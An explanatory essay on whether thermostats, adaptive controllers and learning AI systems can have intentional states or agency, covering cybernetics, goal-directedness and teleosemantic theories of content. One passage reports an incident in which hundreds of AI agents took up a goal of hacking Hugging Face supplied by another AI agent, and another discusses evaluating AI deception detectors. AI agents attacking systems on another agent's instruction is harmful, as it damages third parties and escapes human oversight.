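# Can artefacts with feedback or learning mechanisms have intentional states or agency?

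## What are intentional states and agency, and why ask about machines?

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and a wish for tea is about tea. Agency is the capacity to act, where acting is more than having effects. Philosophers have studied both mainly in human beings. But engineers have long built devices that correct their own errors, such as thermostats that keep a room warm without supervision. They now also build devices that change with experience, such as AI systems that get most of their abilities from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. So it is reasonable to ask whether any state inside such a device is about the world, and whether the device ever acts for a goal of its own.

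### Being about something

The term "intentionality" entered modern philosophy through Franz Brentano, who wrote in 1874 that every mental phenomenon is directed at some object and that no physical phenomenon shows anything like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry explains the idea by comparing the mind to a bow with arrows for many different targets.

The image fails in one respect, because a thought's target does not need to exist. If Cleopatra kisses Caesar, both must exist. But a reader can love Anna Karenina or admire Sherlock Holmes, neither of whom ever lived. Loving looks like a relation between two things, as kissing is, yet one of the two can be missing. This led Brentano to wonder whether "relation" was the right word. The same puzzle arises with simple machines. Suppose a thermostat is set to 20 degrees in a room at 15. If the setting is about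 anything, it is about a temperature that the room does not have.

A thought can also be false. Smoke means fire in the sense that it does not occur without fire, so it is never a false sign of fire. But a person can use the word "fire" where nothing is burning, by mistake or to mislead. A state that presents things as being a way they are not is said to misrepresent them. A theory of content, which is what a state represents to be the case, has to allow for misrepresentation, and this is hard to do. The mercury in a thermometer rises and falls with the temperature, so it carries information about the temperature. If the tube cracks and the two no longer vary together, nothing in the old correlation makes the new reading false rather than just different. The theory therefore needs a standard of correctness, and one popular proposal bases it on what the device or organ is for.

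Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, uses error to separate minds from instruments. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there is none is mistaken, but Keshet holds that a thermometer with the wrong reading is malfunctioning rather than mistaken. Many people will share this intuition, but it does not settle much by itself. Calling something a malfunction already grants that the device was supposed to do something else, and philosophers who derive content from function hope to explain error in terms of what a thing is supposed to do.

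Intentionality covers more than intending in the everyday sense. An intention to buy milk has it, but so do a hope, a fear and a belief about last year's election. The term "intentional action", however, keeps the everyday sense and refers to something done on purpose.

Intentions differ from beliefs in a way that matters for machines, which the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated with a shopping list. A shopper's list sets out what should go into the bag, so if the list and the bag differ, the shopper has made a mistake. A detective who follows the shopper and records each purchase may end up with the same list, but if that list differs from the bag, the list is wrong. Beliefs and perceptions work like the detective's list, while desires and intentions work like the shopper's. A thermostat has a candidate for each role, a measurement that ought to match the room and a target that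 the heating ought to make the room match, though whether either really represents a temperature is a separate question.

Aboutness also differs from consciousness, which concerns what it is like to be in a state, such as the felt quality of a pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers think that solving the problem of intentionality would not automatically solve the problem of consciousness. A minority ground aboutness in experience, and on their view a machine that feels nothing has no states that are about anything. That claim needs an argument, because it does not follow from the definition of aboutness.

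### Borrowed meaning

A road sign with a leaping deer on it means that deer cross the road ahead, but only because a road authority chose the picture and drivers know how to read it. The sign has derived intentionality, which is meaning that a thing has only because someone designs, uses or interprets it that way. A driver's belief that deer cross the road ahead is about deer without anyone having to interpret it or agree on a convention for it. On the usual view, the belief has original intentionality, which is meaning that does not come from anyone's design, use or interpretation.

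Philosophers needed this distinction to answer an objection to Brentano, which was that sentences are about things but are not mental. They replied that sentences have only a lesser kind of intentionality, which derives from the people who use them.

It is easy to grant that machines have derived intentionality. The "19" on a thermostat's display means 19 degrees for the same sort of reason that the deer sign means deer. The dispute is over whether any artefact has original intentionality, given that somebody designed it and somebody reads it. Keshet uses the word "intrinsic", and requires both that the state's meaning is not derived and that the state has meaning *for* the subject that is in it. A state in a wasp's brain might meet only the first requirement, if its content depended on nobody's interpretation but meant nothing to the wasp. So an argument that machines fail Keshet's test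 does not show that all their meaning is derived. The philosopher Daniel Dennett doubts that even human beings have original intentionality.

### From having effects to acting for reasons

Agency requires more than having effects, and more than having a function. Acid acts on metal, but a theory that counted this as agency would be too broad, because agency would then be everywhere. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, points out that glaciers interact with their surroundings but are not supposed to achieve anything, so they cannot do it well or badly. A heart has a function and can fail to perform it, but it is still not an agent.

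Much twentieth-century philosophy came at the subject from the human end. On what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry calls the standard conception, which goes back to Anscombe and Donald Davidson, to have agency is to be able to act intentionally, and acting intentionally goes closely with acting for a reason. Someone who turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar has done both things, though only the first on purpose; alerting the burglar counts as an action because it rides on one that was intentional. Davidson added a causal theory. A movement is an intentional action if the agent's beliefs and desires cause it in the right way. A bird that flies to a branch because it wants a berry and believes there is one there would qualify, if birds have beliefs and desires. (Davidson thought they do not, on the grounds that such attitudes require language.)

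Harry Frankfurt described a more demanding grade of agency, arguing that persons differ from other agents in caring about their own motives. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. Many people have this kind of reflection in mind, along with long-term plans and policies for one's own conduct, when they deny that a machine could be an agent.

Minimal agency is the least that a system needs to count as acting. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers who start from human intentional action find it difficult to say anything positive about these simpler forms of agency. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues try to do so by describing a minimal agent as a unified thing, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm. Bacteria fit this description. Barandiaran and colleagues also require a metabolism, which rules out all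 machines built so far.

Most of the dispute about simple machines concerns the most minimal forms of intentional states and agency. Nobody thinks that a thermostat reflects on its motives, but people disagree about whether it, or something a little more elaborate, meets the lowest threshold, and about what that threshold is.

The grades need not form a single scale. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, scores systems on five dimensions: how far they are goal-directed, how far they run and learn without outside intervention, how directly they affect the world, how far ahead they plan, and whether they act for reasons. (Dung calls the last of these "intentionality", but it is not the aboutness defined above.) A person with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with the eyes, scores high on everything except effect on the world. A pocket calculator has no goals even in the weakest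 sense, because there is no state that it keeps steering back to, whereas a chess program can be easier to understand as trying to capture the opponent's queen. Such profiles are useful for comparing systems, but a sceptic can still doubt that the chess program's score measures agency at all.

### Why machines

One reason to ask about machines is safety. In *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) argues that the safety of an autonomous AI system depends largely on its goals and beliefs. A drone that delivers pizzas could deliver bombs if it had a different goal. A drone with a harmless goal is still dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address, because it will put the pizza down in traffic. If "goal" and "belief" are only figures of speech when applied to a drone, it would be useful to know which features of the drone they describe.

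Levine considers the reply that software has no goals and that the goal belongs to the human operator. Levine thinks this is right for calculators, but it fits less well with an incident in July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face after another AI agent, not a human, supplied it. The incident shows that the goal need not be the operator's, but it does not show that the goal was the agents' own, because it still came from another machine.

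The same problem arises with honesty, because deciding whether a system has deceived someone requires knowing roughly what it believed and wanted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) compares this with judging what a dog near unattended food believes. The dog fairly clearly wants the food, so its behaviour is good evidence of its beliefs. With a language model, a system that produces text, both the beliefs and the goals are uncertain, and many combinations of them could explain the same output. A model that only converses is even harder to judge, because when it contradicts itself, there are no other actions to compare with what it says.

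Responsibility is another reason to ask whether machines have agency. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) sets three conditions for free will: intentional agency, having alternatives, and control over what one does. List proposes applying the same conditions to people and AI systems.

The question also has an older philosophical interest. If human beings are physical things and human thoughts are about the world, then some arrangement of physical parts is enough to make a state about something. Fred Dretske, whose work is important in the debate over learning, described the task as showing how to "bake a mental cake using only physical yeast and flour". Machines are useful for testing which arrangements are enough, because their makers know what went into them and can add or leave out one component at a time.

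### Five test cases

The machines below run from a simple regulator to the AI systems now in use.

- A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a target and turns on the heating when the room is too cold. Engineers call this negative feedback. The designer fixed the whole arrangement, and it does not change with use.
- An adaptive controller also works to reduce the gap between a measurement and a target, but it changes its own settings in the light of its errors. An autopilot of this type can alter how strongly it moves the control surfaces when the aircraft starts to respond differently.
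- An image classifier sorts pictures into categories. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, which spreads its bets over 1,000 possible labels. In training it receives the correct label after each attempt and adjusts its internal connections to do better, and its answer has no influence on which picture comes next.
- A game player trained on reward gets a score instead of the correct answer. DQN, from 2015, reached human-level performance on Atari video games with only the pixels on the screen and changes in the score to go on. Its moves affect what it meets next, so a move that earns nothing now may open the way to a high score later.
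- A language model working as an agent starts out as a network that learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The first chatbots answered a prompt and stopped; their successors, as Levine describes them, browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) asks whether the thing to assess is then the model, the larger system or the environment as well, and the answer may make a difference to the verdict.

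### Meaning without action, action without meaning

For each machine, we can ask whether any of its states mean anything and whether any of its outputs are actions. Davidson's theory connects these questions tightly, because if an action has to be caused by beliefs and desires, a machine whose states have no content cannot act. Keshet argues similarly that being answerable for what one does requires intrinsic intentionality and a capacity to take one's actions as one's own, and that language models have neither. But this is a high grade of agency, so a language model could still be a minimal agent even if Keshet is right.

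Unless we accept Davidson's theory, the answers about intentional states and agency can differ. Barandiaran and colleagues credit bacteria with action without supposing that they represent their goals. List reports that Luciano Floridi sees current AI systems as a new form of agency without any human-like intelligence.

AlexNet seems to have the opposite combination, representation without agency. Roughly, Dretske holds that an internal state comes to represent something when a system learns to let that state drive its behaviour because the state correlates with that thing. Butlin points out that AlexNet seems to qualify. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training ties that pattern to the output "panda" because of this correlation. On Dretske's account, the output should then also be an action. Butlin thinks this is wrong, since the network performs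 a function but pursues no goal, and concludes that Dretske's conditions for agency are too weak.

People disagree in similar ways about language models. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that they have rich internal representations but no unified beliefs or intentions. The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod argues that the words they produce really are about things, because the models produce those words by using a mapping between their internal states and the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) replies that even if Grindrod is right about the words, that would not be enough to give the models mental properties.

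Dennett would not separate the question of intentional states from the question of agency. His "intentional stance" is a strategy for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and expecting it to act accordingly. Where this strategy works well enough, Dennett thinks no further fact is needed before we can speak of the thing's beliefs or actions.

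## Does feedback control give a machine a goal?

The modern debate about machine purpose began with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), a seven-page paper by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow. They argued that an observer can find purpose in the way a thing behaves, and that some machines have purpose in the same sense as animals do. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to work out where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell arrived. The predictor was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as closing the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. The paper helped to found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

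### Purpose as a kind of behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues describe an object by its input, meaning any outside event that changes it, and its output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings. They deliberately leave out its internal structure because they want categories that apply equally well to a cat and a torpedo.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" divides behaviour into active, where the object supplies the energy, and passive, where the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and otherwise random. A goal is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to another object or event. Purposeful behaviour is "teleological" if signals from the goal keep correcting it on the way. A snake's strike at a frog is too fast for such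 correction, so it is purposeful but not teleological. Some teleological behaviour is also predictive. A cat runs towards where the mouse will be, whereas an amoeba only follows the source it reacts to.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the view that all machines have purposes. Engineers design a roulette wheel to have none. A clock serves its owner's purpose and runs in an orderly way, but its movement isn't directed towards any final condition. A gun can also serve a purpose, but someone can just as well fire it at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because heading for the target is part of how it runs, and the paper calls such machines "intrinsically purposeful".

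Negative feedback steers the torpedo towards the ship, just as it keeps a room at the temperature set on a thermostat. Rosenblueth and colleagues define teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. This removes one old objection to teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, which was that it seemed to make a future event cause a present one. The torpedo's rudder moves in response to the present gap between the torpedo and the ship.

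The paper is not quite consistent, as Nahas (2025) points out in *Organisms as Agents*. It says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to need negative feedback, but it also treats the snake's strike as purposeful without it. Nahas suggests that the meaning of "feedback" has shifted. A signal from the frog sets off the strike, but no further signals guide it.

The paper's most striking evidence concerns feedback that goes wrong. A machine that steers towards a moving light can miss it by correcting too strongly. Suppose it turns by two and a half times the error at each check. If it starts 10 degrees off to the left, it turns 25 degrees and ends up 15 degrees off to the right. The next correction leaves it 22.5 degrees off to the left, and the one after that almost 34 degrees off to the right. Patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, behave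 very similarly. They look normal at rest, but when one of them carries a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. The paper suggests that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

This is good evidence that voluntary movement depends on feedback, but weaker evidence that feedback is enough for purpose. We know what the patient is trying to do because the doctor asked for it and the patient agreed; we didn't learn it from the oscillation.

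### Which temperature is the heater's goal?

A heated room shows how hard it can be to read a goal off a feedback loop. Household thermostats usually switch the heating fully on or off, but the arithmetic is easier with a heater whose output is proportional to the gap between the room temperature and the set point, the target value on the dial. Let T be the room temperature, and let the set point be 20 degrees. Suppose that T changes, in degrees per hour, at the rate

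−0.1(T − outside) + 0.9(20 − T)

The first term is heat leaking through the walls, and the second is the heater. If it is 0 degrees outside, the expression simplifies to 18 − T. A room below 18 warms up and a room above 18 cools down, so the temperature settles at 18. A room that starts at 10 reaches about 15 after an hour, then warms more and more slowly towards 18.

The room never reaches 20 degrees. At 18 degrees it loses 1.8 degrees per hour, and the heater, responding to the 2-degree gap, supplies exactly enough heat to offset that loss. The heater stays on only while there is a gap, so if the room did reach 20, the heater would supply nothing and the room would cool.

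Engineers call this proportional control, and the standard way to correct the shortfall is to add a term that accumulates past error. For example, the heater might supply an extra 0.2 degrees per hour for each hour the room has been one degree too cold. This extra heat keeps growing while the room is below 20, so the temperature can no longer settle at 18. It can settle only at 20, where the error is zero and the accumulated term alone supplies the 2 degrees per hour that the room loses.

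By the 1943 paper's account, the proportional controller's goal could be either 18 or 20. It is 18 if the goal is the final condition that the system reaches, and 20 if the goal is the value from which the controller measures its error. Watching the heater does not settle the matter, because 0.9(20 − T) equals 1.8 + 0.9(18 − T). A heater that corrects towards 20 gives out exactly as much heat, at every temperature, as one that corrects towards 18 and adds a constant 1.8, so an observer who may not look inside cannot tell them apart.

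Varying the outdoor temperature helps a little in deciding whether the goal is 18 or 20 degrees. The room settles at 19 when it is 10 degrees outside and at 17 when it is −10, so the controller does not hold the room at 18 in particular. (The control theorist William Powers later turned this kind of disturbance into a test.) The heater always stops at 20, which is a reason to prefer 20 as the answer. But an owner who knows that the room settles below the dial setting might turn the dial to 20 to get 18. The owner's goal is then 18, although the machine still compares the room's temperature with 20.

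I think most engineers would open the box, find the dial and the part that does the subtraction, and conclude that 20 is the machine's goal. But that conclusion relies on internal structure, which the 1943 method leaves out, and it assumes that the dial's position stands for a temperature. With the accumulating controller the puzzle mostly disappears, since the dial setting, the resting point and (normally) the temperature the owner wants are all 20, though this doesn't show which of them makes 20 the goal.

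### Taylor's objections and the 1950 reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper on many points. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he noted that if behaviour is any change in a thing relative to its surroundings, then a still object behaves whenever other things move around it, as a parked car would when traffic goes past. That looks like a slip that a better definition could repair.

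Taylor also restated negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object to oppose whatever it is doing. This description seems to fit the heater and does not mention a goal, which is a more serious problem for the view that feedback gives a machine a goal than it first appears. A goal comes in only when somebody picks out one state as the one that matters, and Taylor doubted that anyone could do this for an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. The heater example partly supports him, because it was hard to discuss the heater without mentioning its dial and its owner.

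On Taylor's own account, an agent with a purpose desires something and has a belief about how to get it. He used both words broadly. In his sense, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold, even if he never thought about the chair. On this account, nobody can use feedback to show that a thermostat has purposes without first showing that it has something like beliefs and desires.

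Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, remarking that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They asked readers to imagine a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They then asked what important difference it would make to the analysis if mechanical sense organs and controls guided the car instead of a human driver.

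The difference between a mechanical car that follows a man and a car with a human driver may not matter for predicting where the car will go, but the mechanical car's purpose is stipulated at the start of the example. A car that stays close behind a man might be trying to run him down or to keep him in its headlights until he gets home, and the two could look identical up to the moment of impact. With a human driver, the driver's intention settles which it was. Some fact must play the same part for the mechanical car, and the similarity of the paths does not supply one.

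Rosenblueth and Wiener answered the charge that the purpose always belongs to some person. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) reports their observation that a weapon could be organised in a way that makes it kill innocent people, contrary to what its designer meant. The machine's goal would then differ from the designer's, which counts against simply equating the two. However, the designer would call such a weapon faulty, and nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether a weapon is faulty or is working properly towards a worse goal.

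Nahas thinks that the whole approach fails because it leaves out the agent. On this view, an artefact gets its purpose from whoever makes or uses it, so a theory that explains all purpose on the model of artefacts leaves no one to supply that purpose. This is a serious objection to the claim that servomechanisms explain purpose in general, but showing that a machine could never be an agent would need a separate argument about what agents are.

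### Pendulums, marbles and leaking rooms

Nahas notes that in their 1950 reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener also widened the theory to include passive purposeful behaviour, with a compass and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. But if a compass needle has a purpose because it swings back to north, a pendulum would seem to have one too, because it swings back to the bottom of its arc.

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that critics such as Taylor had criticised the closed-box method and the word "teleological", while both sides accepted the notion of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. The heating equation shows why intuition is not enough. The leak through the walls has the same mathematical form as the heater. Each changes the room's temperature at a rate proportional to its distance from another temperature, which is 20 for the heater and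 the outdoor temperature for the leak. On Taylor's wording the leak is negative feedback too, since a warmer room loses heat faster, but nobody thinks that an unheated house has the goal of reaching the outdoor temperature.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science who defended a version of the cybernetic view, tried to say what else a system needs to have a goal. His theory starts from two features, plasticity and persistence. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistent if it compensates for disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. One of his examples is how the body keeps the blood at about 90% water. When the water content gets too high or too low, the kidneys change how fast they remove water and the muscles change how fast they release it.

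A marble in a bowl is also plastic and persistent, because it rolls back to the bottom from any side. Nagel therefore added that the variables involved must be independent, so that each can, within limits, take any value regardless of the others. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, gives a counterexample to each reading of this condition. If a system only needs two independent variables, a pendulum qualifies when its bob hangs from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature. If it needs two independent forces that restore the resting state, a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath qualifies. If those forces must also be coordinated with each other, the condition wrongly excludes the kidneys and muscles, each of which responds only to the blood.

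Nagel's later version required the balance between disturbance and correction to come from the system's own organisation and not from the laws of nature alone. His example was the governor on a steam engine, a pair of spinning weights that spread apart as the engine speeds up and so reduce the steam. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any spread of its arms. This seems a promising way to distinguish the heater from the leak, since someone can unplug the heater's sensor and the room will go on leaking. Bedau replies that the marble in the bowl meets the same condition, since someone can smash the bowl and the marble will no longer return.

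The 1943 paper excluded the marble differently, by requiring that the object supply its own energy. This rules out the marble but not a candle flame, which burns its own fuel and recovers its shape after a draught, yet does not seem to be trying to do anything. Admitting the compass meant abandoning the requirement anyway. Bedau concludes that no purely descriptive condition will succeed, because the theory tries to do without the notion of value.

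Nagel himself had doubts about how objective the boundary between goal-directed and other systems is. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures Teleology Revisited* quotes a passage in which he recalls that people once regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed because they thought each was heading for its natural place. He thought it an open question whether the current classification always rests on real differences between systems. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, goes further, suggesting that the things we classify as goal-directed may have little in common except that they remind us of someone aiming at something.

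### A cat at an empty mousehole

The theory would still have a problem with failure even if it could exclude marbles perfectly. In the 1943 account, a system reaches its goal with the help of signals from the goal, as a torpedo does when it picks up the sound of a ship. The philosopher Israel Scheffler, who criticised the cybernetic theory in a 1959 article and a 1963 book, asked what makes a cat's behaviour directed at a mouse when the cat crouches in front of a mousehole and there is no mouse. No mouse is sending signals, and the cat cannot end up in any relation to a mouse that does not exist. As Tugby reports Scheffler's point, the crouching is just as compatible with waiting for a bird.

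The heater has a version of this problem too. When the room is at 15 degrees, the signals come from the room at that temperature, and none come from the target of 20 degrees. Something other than those signals must therefore make 20 degrees the target.

The natural reply of looking at what the cat would do can fail in two ways. The cat would chase a mouse if one appeared, and would keep chasing if it dodged, but it would also go for a bowl of cream if one appeared. Scheffler insisted that this does not make cream the goal of its crouching. The test can also miss a goal the cat does have. Tugby imagines an owner who would hand the cat some salmon just as a mouse came out. The cat would then ignore the mouse, though it had been waiting for one.

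It doesn't help to add that the cat would catch the mouse if nothing got in the way. It is impossible to list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is just anything that prevents the catch, the added claim is true by definition.

Simple controllers avoid some of these problems. A heater responds to one quantity, and an engineer can work out what it would do at every temperature, so the bowl of cream problem does not arise. Persistent failure is harder to handle. Tugby discusses a bird of prey that is trying to kill but systematically misses slightly and only wounds. Judged by its behaviour, actual or hypothetical, its goal is to wound. The proportional controller is like that bird if its goal is 20 degrees, since on a freezing day it always stops at 18. The accumulating controller raises the same problem if its sensor reads three degrees too high, because it will then hold the room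 at 17 as reliably as it used to hold it at 20. On a purely behavioural theory, it is now a sound machine with a new goal, so we cannot say that it has made an error.

Tugby responds by treating goal-directedness as a real power of a system, which can be directed at an outcome that never happens, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. This allows for unreached goals, but it doesn't settle whether the power in our heater is directed at 18 or 20 degrees. Okasha argues that if any real feature unites goal-directed processes, the best candidate is an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. Such a state can exist without the mouse. It can also exist in a salmon swimming towards the stream where it hatched, even if that stream has since dried up. Okasha thinks the salmon is a counterexample to any definition in terms of feedback alone.

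The drawback is that purpose now depends on representation. Tugby finds it hard to see how simple goal-directed systems could literally have inner representations. The dial on the heater might be one, but it may have only derived meaning, like a road sign, because the designer chose its scale.

### Regulation as a minimal form of aboutness

Sarosiek (2025), in *Regulatory Intentionality in Artificial Systems*, argues that regulation comes before representation, and that representations, where they exist, are tools that some regulators use. On this view, a system that keeps certain quantities within limits can succeed or fail at doing so, and its activity is therefore "about" those quantities and whatever disturbs them, in a thin sense that requires neither consciousness nor a living body.

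To stop this from applying to everything, Sarosiek sets six conditions:

- The system's own processes maintain its organisation, and nothing outside directs them all.
- Error signals guide what it does.
- There are identifiable quantities whose stability counts as success.
- It applies the same principle across different circumstances, with suitably different responses.
- Its way of regulating changes with experience. (Sarosiek calls this plasticity, but it is not what Nagel meant by the word.)
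- Its range of responses is wide enough to match the disturbances it has to deal with.

Regulation comes in degrees. A thermostat responds when one quantity departs from a fixed value, an adaptive system changes its own settings, and more advanced regulators use internal models to anticipate disturbances and plan for them.

It is not clear whether the thermostat qualifies, because Sarosiek gives it as an example of the simplest grade, with an extremely thin aboutness, but then excludes it for lacking the last three conditions. The paper is also inconsistent about what the conditions establish. In one place they describe systems that behave as if they were about something, "without implying that they truly are", and in another they may amount to minimal forms of genuine intentionality. The abstract of the conference talk, *A Cybernetic Approach to the Intentionality of Artificial Systems*,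 makes the stronger claim that even simple self-adjusting systems have a minimal form of intentionality. Only the stronger reading answers whether a machine can have intentional states, so it is the one worth testing.

On this account, a system's goals are attractors, states it tends towards, as defined by the limits it has to stay within. Suppose the accumulating controller's heater can supply at most 3 degrees per hour and it is −20 outside. At 20 degrees the room would lose 4 degrees per hour, more than the heater can replace, so the temperature settles at 10. If the goal is whatever state the system tends towards, the goal is now 10 and the heater has achieved it. The sensible description is that the heater is running at full power and the room is still 10 degrees below the target of 20.

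Sarosiek could reply that the limits define the goal and that 10 degrees is outside them. This is a better answer, but something has to set the limits. For an animal's body temperature, they might be the values beyond which the animal dies. A heater works equally well in a room at 10 degrees, which is too cold only because of the dial setting and the people who live there.

Goals that do not exist are even harder to explain in terms of regulation. Sarosiek describes regulation as directed at disturbances and magnitudes in the environment, which do exist. When a salmon swims toward a stream that has dried up, perhaps it is regulating the match between the smell of the water and a smell it remembers. But then its swimming is directed at a smell, not at the stream. To say that it is directed at the stream, we would have to claim that the remembered smell represents the stream, and regulation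 was supposed to explain representation.

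## How can a function give an internal state its meaning?

If a salmon's remembered smell represents a stream, something must connect the two. The simplest proposal is that a state means whatever causes it, but then no state could be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives an example. Cats usually cause Joan's belief that there is a cat nearby, but one evening a small fox causes it. We want to say that Joan is wrong, but on this proposal her state means "a cat or a small fox", so she is right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because each apparent error adds another alternative to the meaning, joined by "or".

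Making the link between a state and its cause stricter doesn't explain how the state can misrepresent. Dretske defined a strict link of this kind, which he called indication. A state indicates a condition only if the condition obtains and, given suitable background conditions, the state's presence makes the condition certain. A state therefore can't indicate something that is not so, and Dretske concluded that representing must differ from indicating.

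### A faulty doorbell

Feser (2010) reports an example that Dretske used to explain what else is needed. A doorbell rings when someone presses the button, so its ringing means that someone is at the door, just as smoke means fire. This is natural meaning, and it cannot be false. If a wiring fault sets off the bell, the ringing does not naturally mean that anyone is at the door, since nobody is. But a householder who finds nobody there will still say that the bell was wrong.

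On Dretske's account of functional meaning, a doorbell's ringing means that someone is pressing the button because the bell has the function of letting people know when someone is. Unlike a bare correlation, a function sets what a state is supposed to indicate, because a thing can fail to perform its function. A state with the function of indicating something is therefore in error when it occurs without that thing.

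But the doorbell gets its function from the intentions of the people who installed it. A theory of original intentionality has to explain intentions, among other things, so it cannot rely on functions that depend on them. Teleosemantic theories, which derive content from functions, therefore need functions that nobody assigned.

### Functions without a designer

Biologists ascribe functions to organs without supposing that anyone designed them. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. According to the selected-effects theory, this is because pumping, unlike the noise, helped the ancestors of today's animals survive and reproduce, which is why hearts exist now. In an influential 1991 definition, the philosopher Karen Neander defined an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of its type did that helped their owners reproduce and so caused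 natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ.

On this definition, an organ can have a function that it cannot perform. A pineal gland too damaged to secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it. Papineau (2016) points out in *Teleosemantics* that success need not be common either. Nearly all sperm die without fertilising an egg, but their function is still to fertilise one. Similarly, vervet monkeys might give most of their eagle alarms because of clouds and aeroplanes. The alarm would still mean "eagle", because looking up helps a monkey only when there is an eagle.

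It matters that the history is one of selection. Larry Wright proposed that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, repeats a well-known objection about a leaking gas hose. The gas poisons anyone who comes close enough to mend the hose, so the leak explains why the hose is still leaking. On Wright's definition, leaking is therefore its function. Hardly anybody accepts that, and the usual remedy is to specify which processes create functions, starting with natural selection.

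### A frog and a pellet

Frogs dart out their tongues at small, dark, moving things. In a pond these are often flies, which the frog eats, but a frog will also snap at a pellet that an experimenter pulls past it. In a simplified version of the biology, the sight of the pellet makes a cell fire, and the firing triggers the tongue. Teleosemanticists agree that selection shaped this mechanism but disagree about what the firing means, and therefore about whether the frog has made a mistake.

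Ruth Millikan, one of the first to develop teleosemantics, treats every representation as a message between a producer and a consumer, where the consumer is whatever uses the message. When a beaver slaps its tail on the water, nearby beavers dive. Diving helps them if there is danger at that place and time and otherwise wastes energy, so the slap means that there is danger there and then. In general, Millikan determines what a message means by looking at the past occasions when the consumer's response helped enough for selection to preserve it, and asking what the message had to correspond to for the response to help in that way. In the frog, the visual system is the producer and the prey-catching system is the consumer. Snapping helped ancestral frogs when there was food in front of them, so the firing means "frog food there", and the frog is wrong about the pellet because the pellet is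 not food.

Critics objected that snapping at a diseased fly, or with a hungry crow close by, did not help ancestral frogs either. Does the firing therefore mean "healthy food with no crow around"? Millikan replies that the visual system could have the function of reporting disease or crows only if it had access to some sign of them. This seems a fair reply, because a small dark thing over a pond is quite a good sign of food but doesn't indicate whether a fly is healthy.

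David Papineau's theory starts from desires. A desire's content is the effect that selection or learning has given it the function of producing, and a belief is true under the conditions that guarantee success for actions based on it. If I want food and a belief makes me go to the fridge, the belief is that there is food in the fridge. Frogs don't seem to have desires that work like this. Papineau notes that separate visual channels guide a frog's snapping, its steering around obstacles and its jumps away from looming threats, and that damage can knock out one ability and spare another. So for frogs he uses a component's specific function, which is the most immediate effect it is there to produce. A heart's specific function is to pump, since oxygen may fail to circulate even when the heart works properly. The prey-catching system's specific function is to catch flying insects, and other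 parts swallow and digest them. The firing therefore means "flying insect in that direction", and the pellet again makes it false.

Shea does without consumers, because brain circuits have so many cross-connections that it is often impossible to say which part is using which. The theory begins instead with what the whole system achieves. A system has a task function if it meets two conditions. It must produce some outcome robustly, which means in response to different inputs and in a range of relevant circumstances. And that outcome must have a suitable history: natural selection favoured it, or the system learned to produce it from feedback, or it helped the organism to stay alive. (Shea also allows deliberate design to take the place of this history, with a restriction that matters for artefacts.)

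On this account, an inner state's content is the condition whose correlation with the state most directly explains how the system performs its task. The firing correlates both with a pattern of light on the frog's retina and with a fly at a certain spot. The correlation with the fly directly explains how the frog catches flies, whereas the pattern of light explains it only because the pattern correlates with flies. So the firing means roughly that there is "something flyish" at that spot, and firing in response to a pellet is still a mistake.

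The robustness requirement excludes cases like the marble in a bowl, which were a problem for theories of goal-directedness. Shea considers a ball that shakes itself and so ends up at the bottom of a crater from many starting points. The ball has no task function, because it shakes in the same way wherever it is.

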